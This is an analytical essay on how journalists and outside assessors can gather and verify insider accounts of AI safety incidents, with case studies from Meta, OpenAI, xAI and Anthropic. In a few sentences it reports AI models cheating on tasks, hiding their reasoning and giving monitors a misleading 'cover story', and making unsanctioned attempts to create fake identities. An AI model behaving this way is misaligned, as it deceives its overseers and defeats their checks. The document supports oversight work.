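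Random selection also gives people some protection, because being one of 60 employees with an appointment attracts less attention than asking to see an assessor. That protection is weaker if the assessor calls one person back to follow up on their account, so it would be wise to invite several others back as well.

Even people who did not choose to be in the sample can answer untruthfully. If a third of those who know of an incident deny it, a reported 20 percent means the true share is 30 percent. As long as nobody invents an incident, the true share is at least as high as the reported one.

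*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses why staff might hold back from an outside reviewer. They may fear for their jobs and pay, or doubt that speaking will change anything. They may also hold back because a review showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help to prove negligence in court.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, interviews that staff trust to be anonymous, and clear instructions from management about what people may tell reviewers. A written release from confidentiality agreements for these interviews would probably help more than general encouragement. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, which seem riskier, since an employee whose bonus depends on a clean review has a reason to hide a breach. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees still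 sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management.

Random interviews often miss rare incidents. If only 12 of the 1,500 employees know that monitoring failed for three weeks, a random sample of 60 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them. An assessor can improve the odds by drawing more names from teams that are likely to see incidents, such as on-call engineers, and then giving each of their answers less weight in the total. These weights can be calculated from each team's known share of the staff, whereas respondent-driven sampling relies on guesses about how many contacts each person has.

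### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic announced an arrangement in October 2026 that could make such interviews possible. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

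Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. That is unusually open, but staff still decide whether to approach METR and what to mention. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Neither CNA nor Clubic reports that Anthropic agreed to this, and neither mentions choosing people at random.

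METR had already interviewed Anthropic staff for a separate project on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and talked to roughly 15 employees. Fifteen people can explain how a company works but are too few to measure how common something is. Even if METR had chosen them at random and none had known of an unreported incident, up to 18 percent of the staff could still have known of one, at the 95 percent confidence level.

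The same assessment used informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. Staff with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who were enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. A similar poll about safety incidents would be even less reliable, since few people would admit on their employer's Slack that they knew of one.

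Redactions also limited what outsiders could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Redaction would be less of an obstacle for a survey of incidents, because a statement that 12 of 60 employees knew of an unreported incident contains no training method or model design that a rival could copy.

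### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's terms leave less room for such interviews. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, instead set out separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope.

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI selects which employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*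 (2026). An insider with something damaging to say would probably have to accept that the company would learn of the contact.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. But an assessor who must ask permission to interview each employee cannot draw a random sample, because the company can refuse access to the people who know most. Sydney Von Arx, whose group helped uncover the German wiki episode, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack.

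thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that also bar Apollo from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of a published report, but it would work badly for a survey. If 12 of 60 employees privately described an unreported incident, OpenAI could hardly attest to the total without knowing what they had said, and Apollo could hardly tell OpenAI without exposing them. Apollo is at least allowed to tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest to something and how that affects Apollo's conclusions.

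Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents, but no interviews about incidents, and states explicitly that this is not employee-level access. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in one large training run. As described in these accounts, neither OpenAI's programme nor Anthropic's provides for private interviews with randomly selected staff.

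For such interviews, the assessor would need a complete staff list, a private room, a written promise that nobody will suffer for taking part, and permission to publish the totals, but not access to model weights or source code. The interviews could begin with the forced-response question, so that even the assessor could not tell from an answer whether that person knew of an incident. Suppose the assessor drew 200 names and 180 people took part, with an estimated 20 percent, or 36 of them, knowing of an unreported incident. The share among all 200 would then be between 18 percent, if none of the other 20 knew of one, and 28 percent, if all of them did. The die and the random draw would each add several percentage points of uncertainty, but the range would still be far narrower than the 1 to 99 percent from 57 volunteers.

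## Taking and checking an account, and what it can establish

Choosing people at random would remove the bias in who gets asked, but someone would still have to check whether their answers are true, as a journalist must with a single volunteer. An interview rarely establishes that by itself, but a careful interviewer breaks the account into separate claims that other people and records can confirm or contradict.

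### The interview, in order

In the earlier example, an on-call engineer knows that a company's misuse monitoring stopped working for three weeks after a release. Suppose the engineer has agreed to talk to a journalist, who has already explained who will learn the engineer's name and that a court could demand it.

The journalist first confirms that the engineer has the job, without creating a record that could expose them. The engineer can hold a payslip or staff badge up to the camera during an encrypted video call. The journalist takes no screenshot and writes only "seen proof of employment" next to a code name. Phoning the company to check, or adding the engineer as a contact on a networking site where colleagues can see the connection, would risk exposing the engineer. A badge proves only employment, so the journalist also asks how the on-call rota works and what an ordinary night's alerts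 look like. Someone who has done the job can answer easily, and another person from the company can later confirm the answers without hearing about the outage.

Next, the engineer tells the whole story without interruption. The journalist then goes back over it to separate what the engineer saw from what they heard or worked out. Suppose the story begins, "Monitoring was down for three weeks and management covered it up." The journalist's questions establish that the engineer saw an empty alert queue on two night shifts, eight days apart. The three weeks came from a colleague, who said that the alerts had stopped on release day and returned three weeks later. The journalist should try to reach that colleague next. The engineer concluded that managers were hiding the outage because nobody announced it to staff. Only the empty queue is first-hand, and the cover-up is a guess, since managers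 may have told the board without telling the night shift.

Hearsay can cause trouble even when it is true. After current and former lab employees published the *Right to Warn* letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for offering few details. Daniel Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in a New York Times article about the letter. By his account, some staff thought Microsoft had skipped proper tests when it added an updated GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The company denied this, and readers could not tell whether anyone had seen the release or colleagues had only talked about it. But the Wall Street Journal later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without a safety committee's approval. AIWI includes that report in its case list, and it may well concern the same episode.

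The journalist then establishes when the events happened and which systems were involved. People often remember the order of events better than the dates, so it helps to ask whether the queue emptied before or after the release, a public holiday or a change of shift. The journalist also needs to know the model's name and version, and whether customers or only staff were using it. At OpenAI in 2026, the odd notes in May, the alarm on 27 June and the crash on 5 July were part of one sequence. A reporter who heard about them from three people, without dates or the name of the system, might have counted three incidents.

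The next question is which written records should exist if the account is true. An outage would leave a gap in the alert log and probably some remarks in the on-call handover notes. The engineer need only describe these records and should not look for them, because searches on a work system leave a trace. A regulator can later request them by name. According to Transformer, almost all whistleblowers try internal channels before they go to the media, so there may also be a complaint on file. A message from the engineer to a manager in March shows what the manager had been told by then, and hindsight cannot have altered it. A missing record counts against the account unless someone can explain why it is missing.

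The journalist also asks the engineer who else was there and would tell the story differently. The engineer might reply that the head of monitoring would say a backup system had covered the gap. The journalist can then test that explanation before the company offers it.

Finally, the two go through the notes and agree what the journalist may publish. Reporters use terms such as "on background" in different ways, so it is safer to use plain sentences such as "I may print that the queue was empty, but not the dates of your shifts." They also agree how to describe the engineer, since "a person who was on call that month" might fit three people and "a person familiar with the matter" could fit hundreds. They should also set the last date on which the engineer can withdraw.

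### How the interviewer affects the answers

The question "How did people react when management ignored the outage?" assumes that management knew about the outage and did nothing. An engineer who isn't sure of either may accept both without noticing.

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group remembered some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. An AI insider who, unlike those students, has a stake in the answer and has spent months reading alarming news about their employer is probably at least as open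 to suggestion. "What happened next?" and "Who knew, and how do you know?" are safer than questions with loaded wording.

The interviewer's reputation can have a similar effect. A nonprofit that campaigns for a pause in AI development may hear a more frightening version of the outage than a trade reporter would, even if the engineer is honest with both. The engineer may want to help, or may leave out the backup system because the interviewer doesn't seem interested in it. An assessor the company chose may hear a more reassuring version. Interviewers should not hide their views, which most sources can look up anyway. They can ask what the company did well, and have someone with a different outlook do a second interview.

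It also helps to record the questions along with the answers, so that an editor can see which details the insider volunteered and which came from the interviewer. If two sources agree on a detail that the interviewer mentioned to both, their agreement is very weak evidence for it.

### How much a second account adds

Suppose that, before anyone talks, the journalist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the outage happened, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60 percent of people in the engineer's position would describe such an outage if it had happened, and 10 percent would describe one even if it had not, through error or malice. The account is then six times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

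new odds = old odds × (chance of the account if true / chance of the account if false)

One account raises the odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 percent, so the claim is still more likely to be false than true. A second, independent account of the same quality multiplies the odds by six again, to 36:9, or 80 percent. But if the second person merely repeats what the engineer told them, they would give the same account whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio for that account is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 40 percent.

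Many real cases fall in between. Two engineers may both have seen the empty queue and then discussed it over lunch. If that makes the second account only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the claim's probability rises to 57 percent.

People who have never met can also make the same error. If the alerts had moved to a new screen, every engineer who looked at the old one would wrongly conclude that monitoring had failed. A contractor who suddenly stopped receiving flagged conversations to review would be a better second source than another engineer, because moving the alerts would not have affected the contractor's work.

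The ratio also depends on how the journalist found the source. If 500 people answer an open call, and each has a 1 percent chance of describing an outage that never happened, the journalist will almost certainly receive at least one false account. A lone account from a large open call is therefore much weaker evidence than the same account from someone the journalist chose because they were on call that month.

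A denial is also evidence. If the initial probability of a monitoring outage is 10 percent, and a second on-call engineer replies that monitoring worked normally, the probability drops to about 5 percent, assuming 40 percent of engineers would say this despite an outage and 90 percent would say it if there was none. If the engineer doesn't reply, the probability stays at 10 percent, as long as people ignore strangers equally often in both cases.

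### Reuters on Meta's chatbot rules

In four well-known investigations of AI companies, more sources did not reliably mean stronger evidence, and the firmest result came from a single document.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that it had reviewed Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules on what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots (reprinted in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*). The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, according to Global News' reprint, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company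 had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had flagged, and it declined to provide the updated rules.

AIWI attributes the disclosure to an anonymous Meta employee, but the source's identity and motive hardly matter now that Meta has confirmed the document. Reuters established what the written rules were and that Meta changed them when a reporter asked. The document does not show how often chatbots behaved this way, although The Wall Street Journal and Fast Company had already reported such behaviour.

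It also does not establish who knew. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, but they may not have noticed every example in the 200 pages. Senator Markey's office stated in a letter to Meta that the company did not revise the guidelines until the Reuters report made them public. Reuters reported that the change came slightly earlier, in response to its questions. Either way, the evidence shows more about how Meta handled the problem than about what anyone there intended.

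### The Financial Times on OpenAI's safety tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to AIWI, the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the process, including one tester of OpenAI's model o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of o3 had days. The sources also criticised OpenAI for running its most demanding tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, only on older and less capable models. They objected, too, that OpenAI had tested *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model that was still being developed.

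In its reply, OpenAI did not deny that the testing schedule was shorter. It said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR published its evaluation of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April. According to a digest of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expressed concern about how little time it was given, and OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. OpenAI said in its system card, a technical report on the two models, that METR's work lasted 15 days and that METR had examined earlier checkpoints.

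OpenAI's own document therefore supports the claims about short testing and checkpoints, at least for one outside tester. It does not establish how long OpenAI's staff had for testing. According to the document, outside assessors also received the final release candidates, which weakens the complaint about checkpoints. The newspaper's eight sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them worked with METR. If one did, METR's statement would partly repeat evidence the newspaper already had.

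Nobody has shown that the shorter tests missed a danger. Testers told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months, which is a good reason to worry about a test lasting days. But in 15 days METR caught o3 cheating on roughly 1 percent of its task attempts, and a longer test might have found much more or nothing new. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one current tester calling the change "reckless", which is an opinion. The claim that OpenAI hurried to keep up with competitors is about motive, and a tester who knows the schedule may not know the reason for it.

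### Business Insider on abuse material at xAI

Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025) reported in September that some workers at xAI had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 of them described explicit material, including requests for abuse content. AIWI attributes the descriptions to the whole group, which more than doubles the apparent number of witnesses.

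Twelve people are still many witnesses for a claim about what they saw in their daily work. Some worked in the same operation and may have talked to one another, but each could describe their own tasks without relying on the others. It matters whether each person saw a request or an output, because a request shows what a user wanted and only an output shows that the model's safeguards failed. Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, describes both AI-generated material and users looking for it, but the 12 accounts do not establish how common either was. In the same coverage, an expert offers the informed opinion that a model is harder to police if it allows some sexual content.

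The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of abuse material, said that xAI had filed no reports for 2024, a year in which NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. AIWI's heading for the case combines this claim with the workers' accounts, which suggests that nobody had reported what they saw, although the workers spoke in 2025 and NCMEC's figure is for 2024.

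xAI set out its position in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley in April 2026. Fernández (2026), writing for the company, stated that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and had submitted more than 135,000 reports to NCMEC in 2025. He also described a complaint from NCMEC that the reports lacked useful details, after which xAI resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. The letter did not address the workers' accounts or explain the zero for 2024. It does make it hard to argue that xAI reported nothing in the year the workers spoke. The large total does not measure how much abuse material Grok produced, since a company that looks harder will file more reports.

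In February 2026 The Washington Post published a further investigation, based partly on accounts from at least seven former employees of xAI and its sister company X. The Independent's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* reports that they accused xAI of weakening safeguards and ignoring staff warnings. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had generated. Adding the seven to Business Insider's 12 could overcount the witnesses, because some people may have talked to both outlets. The leaked documents that the Post obtained are better corroboration, because they do not depend on anybody's memory.

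### Axios on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely.

The article's claim that both companies hold stronger unreleased models is well established, since both have shown this publicly, for example by using the models to prove mathematical results. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also described one such model in August. But Anthropic explained that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so keeping a model internal is not by itself a sign that staff fear it.

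Other claims are factual but harder to check. Sources said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for human monitors. Mills gave no dates, model names or descriptions of the tests, perhaps to protect the sources. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) is easier to check because readers can ask the UK's AI Security Institute about the 19 unsanctioned actions the article lists. The institute documented these actions during cybersecurity tests, and they included attempts to create fake online identities.

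People who believe a model is too dangerous to release, or who fear that executives will put profits first, are expressing opinions. They may be unusually well informed, but they can still be wrong, and some insiders told Mills that the problem could be fixed.

"Many employees" is a claim about numbers, and two dozen sources cannot establish what thousands of people think. Axios described the sources as familiar with the internal debates, and some of what Mills reported came from people outside the companies, so some sources may have been describing their colleagues' views as well as, or instead of, their own.

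OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quoted, neither company disputed that many employees were worried or said how many were.

The claim then became stronger as others repeated it. In Axios' own headline, employees warned that the models were too powerful "to ever release", which is stronger than the claim in the article. IBTimes UK reported that Senator Brian Schatz described the alarm as nearly universal. Representative Greg Casar's response fits the evidence better. He wrote that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, who could then explain what they had seen themselves.

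### The ladder of inference

One sound insider account can support weaker conclusions, but stronger ones require evidence that even many accounts rarely provide.

| Question | What an account can establish | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Often a great deal, if the person saw it | A record or an independent witness |
| How did the company handle it? | What the person saw managers do | Messages and decisions from other teams |
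| Where should someone look next? | Names of logs, teams and dates | Power or permission to look |
| How often does it happen? | That it happened at least once | A random sample or a complete log |
| Is it typical of the company? | Very little | Evidence from teams that the source does not know |
| Why did managers do it? | The reasons they gave | What they wrote when they decided |
| Is the company worse than its rivals? | Almost nothing | The same measurement at each company |

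An account can show investigators where to look next, a use that deserves more attention than it gets. Even an account far too weak to publish may justify a request for one log. If an engineer can name the alert log and the two weeks that matter, an inspector could settle in an afternoon a question that ten more interviews might leave open.

Motive is hard to establish because insiders seldom see how a decision is made. In the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, both sides agree that the dismissals took place but disagree completely about the reason.

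Comparisons between companies can mislead even when the data on events is good. Most of the 19 actions that the UK institute documented came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute ran several times as many tests on Mythos 5 as on Sol, the two models may have misbehaved at similar rates. Comparisons based on insider accounts have a further problem, because one company's staff may be more willing to talk than another's.

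Silence does not belong on the ladder, because it does not show that a company is safe. xAI's zero reports for 2024 could mean that it had nothing to report, that it did not look, or that it did not report what it found.

### Mistaken, invented and planted accounts

False accounts probably come most often from honest mistakes. For example, an engineer who saw an empty alert queue may not have known that the alerts had moved elsewhere. A journalist can guard against this by considering what else could explain the empty queue and by asking someone who maintains the system.

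An invented account may come from an outsider who has read all the press coverage of the company. They can repeat published facts fluently but will struggle with dull, unpublished ones, such as what happens at the end of a shift. Mentioning a false detail to see whether the source accepts it is a poor test. The broken glass experiment suggests that honest witnesses may accept it too, and that it could distort their memory of the real event.

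Some people plant a false story to discredit whoever publishes it. In 2017 a woman told The Washington Post that Roy Moore, a US Senate candidate, had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. Reporters phoned the company where she said she worked and learned that it had no employee of that name. They also found a fundraising page on which someone with her name wrote of taking a job to fight the mainstream media, and later saw her enter the offices of Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover stings on journalists. The Post reported the attempted deception and did not honour her off-the-record agreement, because she had obtained it in bad faith. Phoning the employer would endanger a genuine AI insider, so a journalist in this field needs a safer check, such as seeing the person's work badge on a video call.

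Money is another possible motive, since someone who has bet against a company's shares would profit from a false scandal. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day of the Axios article. The article may not have caused the fall, and there is no evidence that anyone planted the story. Even so, a recipient should ask sources about their financial interests, including shares in a rival.

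Companies can plant material as well. An employer that suspects a leak can give each suspect a slightly different version of a document and see which one appears in print. Elon Musk has said Tesla did this by varying the number of spaces between sentences in emails. A journalist who publishes a planted figure makes an error and exposes the source. Checking figures against a second document reduces both risks.

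### Fairness to the people accused

The company should receive the specific allegation and enough time to look into it, because a vague question such as "Do you have problems with monitoring?" gives it nothing to investigate. Reuters asked Meta about its document before publishing. Meta confirmed the document, explained it and identified what it had changed, which made the story more accurate as well as fairer.

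The journalist should then read the reply closely to see what it disputes. When OpenAI denies that it compromised on safety, it is disputing a judgement, and the number of days may still be right. If the company in the monitoring example produces an alert log without a gap, it is disputing the event, and the journalist may have to drop the story. "No comment" is neither a denial nor an admission, because lawyers often advise it whether or not the claim is true.

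Transformer points out that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee. A grudge is a reason to check an account more carefully, but it does not show that the account is false. The journalist can answer the accusation only with evidence that does not depend on the source's character.

The account should also be fair to individuals. The engineer's story might make a junior colleague who missed the empty queue look responsible, although a manager had left that colleague to watch four systems alone. A job title or team name is usually enough to identify a person, unless they had real authority over the decision. Anyone colleagues could recognise from the story should have a chance to give their own version before publication.

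### What removing details costs

Protecting a source usually means removing the details that others would need to check the account. In a private statement, the engineer might name the model, the two night shifts and the manager who decided to keep the model available. After the journalist removes everything that could identify the engineer, readers may learn only that monitoring at a major AI company failed for several weeks.

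Karl Koch's remark about a company that had no working monitoring for three to four weeks may be entirely accurate, but it is hard to check because it could be about any developer. The company cannot rebut it, and a second witness may not recognise the event and so may never come forward to confirm it. Researchers who compare lists of incidents cannot tell whether the outage already appears on another list.

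Readers also have to give the shortened, published account less weight than the journalist gives the full, private one. The full account was six times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, so it raised the journalist's estimate from 10 to 40 percent. Suppose the shortened account is only twice as likely if the claim is true, because its vague wording could hide many errors. It should then raise a reader's estimate from 10 to about 18 percent. To justify a higher estimate, the reader has to trust the journalist's checking.

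The journalist can make that trust easier to justify by describing the checks without describing the source. For example, the journalist might write that two people with direct knowledge gave matching accounts in separate interviews, that neither knew what the other had said, and that the journalist saw a message written at the time. The journalist should also explain that dates and names are left out to protect the two people. The full version can stay with an editor or a lawyer, or go to a regulator if the engineer agrees, so that someone else can test the claim against the company's records.
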